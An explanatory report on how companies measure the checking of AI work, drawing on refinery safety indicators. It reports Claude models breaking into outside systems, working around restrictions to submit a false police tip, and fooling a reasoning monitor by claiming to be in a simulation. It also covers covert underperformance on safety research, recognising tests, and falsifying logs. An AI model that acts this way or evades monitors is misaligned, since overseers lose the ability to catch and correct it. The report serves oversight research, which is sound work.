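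OpenAI's September report includes a figure that comes closer to measuring checking. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is best classed as an activity measure, and it is hard to interpret. A researcher might intervene to correct a serious mistake or because they changed their mind. If the rate fell, the agents might be making fewer mistakes, or the researchers might be paying less attention.

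Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more work, about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This split doesn't measure how well people reviewed the work, because a person can make every planning decision and still miss a bug in the result.

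### Tests of the automated monitors

The companies' monitors are AI systems that look for dangerous behaviour by other AI systems. Anthropic published tests of its monitors after Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online.

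Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff discovered those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

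It is encouraging that the scan found all four incidents again, but four is a small sample, and Anthropic already knew about them. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cybersecurity filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and the filters in the automatic mode of its programming tool would have blocked two. New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this claim as true.

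These are test-failure measures, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a miss. But three cases are too few for a reliable catch rate. Anthropic had also developed some of the monitors in response to these incidents, so the results may overstate how well those monitors would catch new ones.

In June, Anthropic reported that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the issues that slipped through human review of its code, according to tokenfeed. This helps show what the automated reviewer could add, but it doesn't measure how good the human reviewers were. If 300 issues had slipped through, the automated reviewer would have caught about 100, whether people had caught 30 others or 3,000.

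### The false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic published a report on unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page gave no description. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms.

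The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it marked as spam in the website's records. It had never reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's call came 81 days after the submission.

Anthropic attributed most of the actions in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. It said it was changing its training to make this less likely and had notified every government agency involved. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This sensible precaution suggests that Anthropic did not yet trust the monitoring.

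The time between an AI system's action and its discovery is a failure-in-use measure, like the time a drilling crew takes to notice a kick. Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 included some long delays:

| What happened | Delay |
|---|---|
| A Claude model broke into outside systems in January | About seven months before Anthropic found it |
| Claude submitted the false police tip in July | 81 days before the police heard about it |
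| A gap opened in an automatic filter for chemical and biological risks | 11 months |

The last of these comes from a cybersecurity blog's commentary on Anthropic's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It resembles the time a plant spends running with broken safety equipment, which few companies in the CCPS survey measured.

These delays aren't a fair sample, because a problem that Anthropic noticed within minutes and fixed the same day would be less likely to make the news. A company that caught nearly everything within an hour could still have three cases like these. The delay for the police tip also combines the time Anthropic took to notice it with the time it took to tell the police, and only the first measures the monitoring. A typical detection time for all known incidents would be much more informative than the worst examples.

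### Rates with different denominators

Some of the published failure counts come with a total. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

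Other rates look far smaller. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety tests of an earlier model, reports that automated monitoring detected Claude getting around restrictions in fewer than one completion in 10,000 and being clearly dishonest in fewer than one in 500,000. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce many during one task. If it breaks a rule once in a run of 1,000 completions, the failure rate is 0.1% per completion but 100% per run. The figures also exclude anything the monitoring did not detect.

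The incident rate in Anthropic's searches for break-ins depends heavily on the total number of transcripts. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although the number of known incidents had gone up. Most of the added transcripts came from work in which a break-in was much less likely. BP's refineries had a similar problem when some counted overdue pipes and others counted measuring points.

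A company can also change how it classifies an incident. Anthropic first described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

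Between those two accounts, Anthropic had written to Congress blaming the configuration error. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later agreed that this "could have been handled better". Amodei was replying to a critic who had also listed the 26% figure among his concerns about the company. He regarded that as ordinary business.

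OpenAI published an unusually clear record of errors in a different kind of work, mathematics. On 6 October it released results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, and it made more corrections later in the month. The three withdrawn manuscripts are escaped errors, meaning faulty work that passed review and was accepted. Because OpenAI keeps a public revision history, outsiders can count the corrections and see how quickly they came. But outsiders can't check most of the code and research inside an AI company the way mathematicians can check a published proof.

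OpenAI also reported in November that its monitors had mostly missed cases in which a model did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developers' intentions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

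This affects how a low rating should be interpreted. If a refinery is safe because it holds very little petrol, its record is little evidence of how well its alarms work, and it may become unsafe when its tanks are full. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

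Jurkovic and colleagues had limited access, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR said none of its conclusions changed. The Baker Panel had visited BP's refineries and found that reported figures did not always match conditions on site. Reviewers working from a company's own report would struggle to find such mismatches.

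Even so, reading a company's evidence closely can reveal mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI would automate research. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much about the risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of AI progress.

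METR had much more access for its November assessment, including to extensive data that Anthropic had not published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

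### Which measures are missing

The published figures on checking are easier to compare if those about automated monitors are separated from those about people:

| | Automated monitors | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity** | 481 million transcripts scanned | Share of successful tasks in which people intervened |
| **Test failures** | Past incidents that each monitor would have missed | None |
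| **Failures in use** | Incidents that the monitors missed or found late | Issues that slipped through code review, without a rate |

None of these figures shows what share of faulty AI work the human reviewers caught, or how much of the code they approved later turned out to be faulty. The second figure would change how readers interpret Claude's 90% share. OpenAI's November report groups its measures under inputs, process and outputs, with no heading for review or errors.

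Readers also can't tell from the two companies' figures which company checks its work better. Claude's 26% is a share of research work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate for tasks that researchers chose to delegate. API gave American refineries a common definition of a serious leak, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify.

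A company may have figures that it doesn't publish. Anthropic needed a collection of issues that people had missed to estimate what its automated reviewer would have caught. It could therefore probably calculate how often reviewed code goes wrong. Its risk report also has sections on code review and on tests of its monitoring. But unpublished evidence isn't always reassuring, and the examples that METR saw in private lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

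## Building indicators for human review of AI work

Any organisation that has people check AI work could measure the share of errors they catch and draw on the refinery indicators to choose what else to measure.

### Matching refinery indicators to AI review

Direct comparisons between refineries and AI companies are rare. The closest is *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by someone who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. It separates evident failures, which operators notice during normal work, from hidden ones, which they may discover only when they need the equipment. A large leak is evident, while a rarely used valve that has stuck open is hidden. When a reviewer stops noticing errors, that failure is also hidden, because the approvals look the same as before. The essay doesn't propose any indicators.

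Two papers propose indicators for human review of AI work, though neither pairs them with refinery indicators. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 measures for companies that use AI to do AI research. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to model a typical AI company and looks for ways its safeguards could weaken even if none broke. The table combines their proposals with one from the ICO. All five pairings with refinery indicators are inferences, and so are the two AI measures marked "inferred".

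| Refinery indicator | Counterpart in AI review | Kind of measure | Who proposed the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | Complaints about minor, visible mistakes | Outcome | Inferred |
| Losses of containment | Escaped errors that someone finds later | Failure in use | Chan and colleagues |
| Overdue inspections | Work waiting for review, or accepted without it | Activity | Carlucci and colleagues, in part |
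| Alarm tests | Planted-error tests | Test failure | ICO |
| Action closure rate | Fixes finished on time after incidents | Activity | Inferred |

Readers complain about misspelt names and broken links because anyone can see them, but they are less likely to notice a wrong formula or a security hole. A company could therefore get fewer complaints because its AI writes more polished text, even if the content is as faulty as before. The comparison between complaints and injury rates is plausible but untested. We would need a study like the one of 1,086 chemical sites to learn whether complaints and serious errors are related.

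Chan and colleagues suggest counting escaped errors by taking a random sample of AI output, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, the company would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects it had, how serious they were and when someone found them. It would then report the share of items with defects and the time taken to find them. Chan and colleagues expect this to take more effort than their other measures of oversight. One difficulty is that people and AI often write different parts of the same item.

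Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking the review backlog by comparing the volume of AI-written code with reviewers' capacity. They also recommend checking the quality of a sample of reviews, because a backlog can shrink when reviewers hurry. A backlog can also shrink because managers decide that fewer items need review, much as Cherry Point could have few overdue valve tests by setting long intervals between tests. Carlucci and colleagues suggest counting exceptions to the rules on what AI agents may do and recording how old each exception is. A similar count of exemptions from review would show whether the review rules had loosened.

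After an incident, staff can complete a fix on paper without correcting the problem, as they could with repairs at BP's refineries. If reviewers miss an error, for example, a manager might add a line to their checklist and close the case. A better test of the fix would be to plant a similar error a month later and see whether reviewers catch it.

### When incidents fall and errors rise

Suppose a company has people check the work of its AI system. The table shows an invented month and a later one, after the company has started to use AI much more:

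| | Month one | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| **Items of AI work** | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| **Faulty items** | 50 (5%) | 120 (3%) |
| **Share of items reviewed** | 95% | 90% |
| **Share of reviewed faults caught** | 80% | 50% |
| **Faulty items caught** | 38 | 54 |
| **Faulty items accepted** | 12 | 66 |
| **Incidents reported** | 2 | 4 |
| **Incidents per 1,000 items** | 2 | 1 |

The number of faulty items that the company accepts has risen more than fivefold, even though the AI makes fewer mistakes, reviewers catch more faulty items than before, and the incident rate has halved.

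The incident rate can fall because only some accepted faults cause a reported problem. One in six did in month one, but only about one in 17 did later. Some of the newer faults may not have caused trouble yet, or people may no longer recognise the trouble they cause. The fall could also be luck. If the true rate were still two incidents per 1,000 items, a month with 4,000 items would have four or fewer incidents about 10% of the time.

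The numbers are invented, but reviewers could plausibly get worse as their workload grows and errors become rarer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites a 2026 analysis of 1,110 open-ended survey responses from Google engineers, in which greater use of AI was associated with both higher output and less stability. Engineers were using the time they saved writing code to check it.

A company's fault rate also depends on where it starts counting. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a program written entirely by AI. The AI introduced an error on 15 of the 105 occasions when it wrote code (14%). Eight errors were in the tests, four were in the code itself, and three were failures to update a test. All 15 were gone before the code entered the project's permanent record, so a study of that record would have found none of them. The invented company counts faults when the work reaches its reviewers.

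The ICO recommends keeping a log of reviewers' decisions, including when they override the AI. The log is useful, but the share of work that reviewers reject is hard to interpret. In the example, reviewers found faults in 4% of the items they read in month one and 1.5% later. The rate fell partly because the AI improved and partly because reviewers missed more of the faults. A manager who assumed that reviewers still caught 80% of faults would conclude that only 1.9% of the work was faulty, when the true figure was 3%.

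Planted errors would separate the two explanations. If the company planted 50 each month, reviewers would catch about 40 in month one and 25 later. The manager could then estimate how many real faults got through:

faulty items accepted = faults caught ÷ (share reviewed × share of planted errors caught) − faults caught

For the later month, this gives 54 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5) − 54 = 66. The formula is valid only if real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones and unreviewed items are as likely to be faulty as reviewed ones. Even then, the estimate is rough, because 50 planted errors are too few to measure the catch rate precisely. With that uncertainty included, the company accepted between 7 and 22 faulty items in month one and between 41 and 110 in the later month. These ranges don't overlap, so the manager could be confident that the problem had grown.

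A dozen planted errors are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an AI system audited small programs containing 12 planted defects. It identified 10, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 55% to 95%. The other two went undetected because the service running the AI was short of capacity and returned no report. A company that checks work with AI should therefore also count the checks that never took place.

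Rechecking a sample of accepted work would detect the decline much more slowly. About 1.2% of accepted items were faulty in month one and 1.7% later. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, auditors would have to recheck about 12,500 items from each month, far more than the company produced. Rechecking is still worthwhile because it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

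The measurements also help the manager choose what to fix. If reviewers read everything but still caught only half the faults, the company would accept 60 faulty items instead of 66. If they still read 90% of the work but went back to catching 80% of the faults in what they read, it would accept 34. A manager who tracked only the backlog would probably choose the first remedy, which is less effective, and might make things worse by telling reviewers to work faster.

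### Deciding when to act

HSE asks managers to set a tolerance for each indicator, beyond which they must step in. People working on self-driving cars and on the risks of advanced AI have adapted this idea, and both versions are useful for human review.

Developers of self-driving cars have to decide whether a car is safe enough to sell before they have crash statistics, so UL 4600, a safety standard for these cars, calls for safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a specific claim in the developer's written argument that the car is safe. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument. For example, a measurement showing that a camera misses 1% of pedestrians becomes an indicator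 only once someone has worked out how many it can miss before the car becomes unsafe.

Koopman's definition resembles Leveson's method of checking the assumptions behind a design. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) likewise describes the indicators as a way to make sure the assumptions in a safety argument are valid. Later work, including *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026), still recommends them. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) also links each indicator to the safeguard or event it concerns, as HSE did for refineries.

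A company that reviews AI work could write down the claim that its reviewers catch at least 75% of serious errors, then test it with planted errors. The invented company would have met this threshold in month one and missed it later. But reviewers who actually catch 80% of serious errors will still score below 75% about 19% of the time on a test with 50 planted errors. Managers should therefore repeat the test after a single bad result before deciding that the claim is false.

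In *Leading and Lagging Metrics (Metrics Episode 6)*, Koopman points out that testing every line of a program once doesn't prove it correct, although leaving half of it untested is clearly a problem. Likewise, reviewing every item of an AI system's work doesn't prove the work correct, although leaving half of it unreviewed is clearly a problem. Koopman adds that people can use minor crashes to predict serious ones only if they know the ratio between them, and that the ratio for human drivers may not apply to self-driving cars. Similarly, an editor who knows that a colleague's spelling mistakes usually come with factual errors may wrongly trust the facts from an AI system that spells perfectly but invents a source.

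These articles explain how to choose indicators but give no evidence that cars with better scores crash less. TRL, a British transport research organisation, also recommends combining leading and lagging indicators, because it thinks a single measure based on traffic statistics is not enough.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes two sets of indicators for advanced AI. Key risk indicators measure how dangerous a system could be, for example by its score on a hacking test, and key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work. A developer first decides how much risk to tolerate, then works out how good the safeguards must be at each level of danger.

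This makes the required catch rate depend on the amount of faulty work. Suppose the invented company will tolerate up to 20 accepted faults a month. In month one, with 50 faulty items and 95% of the work reviewed, reviewers must catch at least 63% of the faults they see. In the later month, with 120 faulty items and 90% reviewed, they must catch 93%. A fixed threshold of 75% would have been stricter than necessary in month one and much too lenient in the later month.

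Campos and colleagues say a developer that can't make its safeguards good enough must pause development until it can. The invented company could instead accept less AI work. If its reviewers catch half the faults and read 90% of the items, it would have to cut its volume from 4,000 items a month to about 1,200 to stay within its limit.

AI developers have been slow to adopt control indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 6% on these indicators, partly because the framework listed safeguards without specifying how well each had to work.

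It is also uncertain whether such indicators give early warning. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) correlated two proposed indicators with the following month's incidents in organisations with no governance of their AI agents. The correlations were about 0.6 for a medium-sized organisation and 0.4 for a small one, but about −0.5 for a large one. The paper suggests that the large organisation's incident rate had levelled off while its indicators kept rising. A threshold that works for a small team might therefore mislead a large company.

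### Errors that take skill to see

Operators can often see, hear or smell a leak. Recognising an error that reviewers have accepted in a computer program or a legal argument may take the same skill that the reviewers are losing. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes, and that errors in scientific papers may not be found until long after publication. The count of escaped errors could then fall because fewer people can recognise them.

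Carlucci and colleagues describe two ways this could happen even if reviewers are careful. An AI system's code often comes with its own explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may check whether the code matches it rather than whether the code is right. Over time the AI also writes more of the tests and documentation that people use to judge its later work, so its mistakes can become part of the standard. Carlucci and colleagues inferred these patterns from public documents and did not observe them inside a company.

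Planted errors are the best response, because the tester knows the answer in advance. Specialists could build a collection of them while they still have the skill, and their successors could use it to test reviewers even if they could not find the errors themselves. Reviewers could also read the work before the AI's explanation, and staff could redo some tasks without AI. Redoing 1% of the invented company's later work would mean 40 items a month, of which fewer than one on average would contain an accepted fault, so this would do more to preserve skills than to measure errors.

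These steps are enough for errors that someone once knew how to recognise, but not for new kinds of error. Even when Texas City's operators saw nothing wrong with overfilling the tower, an outside engineer could have measured the level and seen that it was too high. Some advanced AI work may have no equivalent measurement.

### New models and new tasks

A refinery can test the same alarm for ten years and compare the results, but a company may replace its AI model several times in that period, perhaps within months, and give each new model harder tasks. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a new model changes the work immediately, while the monitoring is still set up for the old one. Reviewers may likewise keep looking for the old model's typical mistakes. A catch rate measured in March could therefore be of little use by June.

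A company should treat each new model as one of Leveson's signposts, a foreseeable change that triggers a review. It could plant a new set of errors based on mistakes the new model has made, and keep some of the old set so it can compare results over time. Koopman expects a self-driving car's error figures to get worse when its developer changes the car or lets it drive in new conditions, and wants them to settle near zero before the car goes on sale. A company could likewise require full review of a new model's work until it knows the catch rate.

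Whether this is enough depends on the volume of work. If planted errors made up 3% of the work, a company with 4,000 items a month could plant 50 in under two weeks. A company with 400 would need more than four months, and might have changed models again by then. Small organisations could pool results if they use the same model for similar work, but differences between their reviewers would make the combined figure less useful to each organisation.

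### The same error in many places

If a thousand companies use one AI model, they may all receive the same mistake at once, whereas two refineries seldom have the same pipe fail on the same day. The invented company's 66 accepted faults could be 66 separate mistakes or one mistake repeated 66 times. If they are repeats, the usual probability calculations don't apply, because the company learns little from each additional copy about how often its reviewers miss other errors.

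Shared errors also make a second AI system less useful as a check on the first. Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses 20% of errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 4%. But if 15% of errors are invisible to both, perhaps because the two models learned from similar data, together they will miss just over 15%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that adding AI reviewers doesn't solve this problem, and recommends instead writing down exactly what a program must do in a form that a computer can test.

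Repetition does help a company that finds an error, because it can search all its other work for copies, much as BP alerted its other refineries after consultants found pressure behind Whiting's rupture disks. The company should report both the number of distinct errors and the number of copies, and tell the model's developer so that other users can search too. Until somebody finds the error, though, every company could accept it.

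The human side carries a similar risk. Carlucci and colleagues expect productivity pressure to relax many safeguards. For instance, people may add exceptions, remove alerts that rarely reveal a problem, and leave the review rules unchanged as the work grows. Each change may look reasonable alone. A manager should therefore look at the indicators together, since a small decline in all of them at once could be worse than a large decline in one.

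### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pipe, which corrodes at the same rate whether or not an inspector is watching, an AI model may behave differently when it is tested. Chan and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly recognise evaluations and change their behaviour in response. MIRI warns that training a model to pass tests for deception could also make it better at deceiving the testers, which would hide a failure that had been evident.

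This problem matters less for planted-error tests than for most others, because they test the human reviewer. Someone can insert the error after the model has finished, so the model has nothing to recognise. It does affect a company that estimates its fault rate from test tasks, since the model may work more carefully on them than on ordinary ones. The best response is to sample real work instead. The company should also keep its planted errors out of the model's training data.

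A model that deliberately hides faults from its reviewers is a harder problem. Planting ordinary errors would reveal little about how well reviewers catch sabotage, since honest mistakes are probably easier to find. Chan and colleagues propose instructing a model to sabotage experiments or insert security holes in a controlled copy of the company's systems, and recording how often the company's checks detect it. They acknowledge that such a test doesn't show whether a model would do this unprompted, and that the artificial setting may affect the result.

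A model might also interfere with the measurements. *Engineering a safer world*, an essay applying Leveson's ideas to AI, argues that AI differs from ordinary machinery because it can act on the people and systems meant to control it. For example, a model could write a false log that hides what it did from the company. The falsified records at Texas City could only have come from people. A company can reduce this risk by storing its logs and test answers where the model can't access them.

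These precautions are probably enough for models that don't try to hide their mistakes. But no existing measure can show that reviewers would catch a model that is trying to evade them.

### How serious an error is

AI work has no equivalent of API's weight thresholds for serious leaks. Chan and colleagues want companies to record how severe each defect is, but they offer no common scale and note that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper. Carlucci and colleagues decided not to rank the hazards they found, because the necessary data on frequency and consequences are not public.

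The law doesn't set a threshold either. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when that oversight is effective as a challenge. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, says that oversight should be proportionate to the risk, which leaves each organisation to judge the risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. That is the right goal, but serious harm may be too rare for a company to measure its progress directly.

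A company can still create its own scale, for example by adapting the scoring that CCPS uses for Tier 1 events and giving each error 1, 3, 9 or 27 points according to the harm it did or could have done. The choice of scale can change the conclusion. If two of the invented company's 12 accepted faults in month one scored 27 points and all the other faults in both months scored one, the totals would be 64 for month one and 66 for month two, and the fivefold rise would almost vanish. The company should therefore plant both serious and minor errors and report a separate catch rate for each.

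A company can track its own progress on a private scale if it keeps the definitions stable, but comparing companies requires a shared scale. The American oil industry took three years to produce a common definition after the CSB asked for one, even with the advantage that spills can be measured by weight.

Even serious incidents with AI agents are hard to compare. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), companies' incident reports describe a single run, while researchers' tests give failure rates over a fixed number of steps. The paper proposes counting every attempt an agent makes at a task and recording whether it finished as approved, stopped safely, went beyond its limits or carried on. This would provide a common denominator but wouldn't measure how much harm each failure did. The paper also reports that the United Nations' scientific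 panel on AI has called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine.

Campos and colleagues point out that the aviation regulator limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. They think regulators should eventually set limits for AI too, and that developers should publish their own until then. Some of the supporting data, such as which activities a company doesn't monitor, could help an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues therefore suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data to an independent auditor in confidence. An auditor with access to several companies' data could also rescore their errors on one scale, which none of the companies could do alone.
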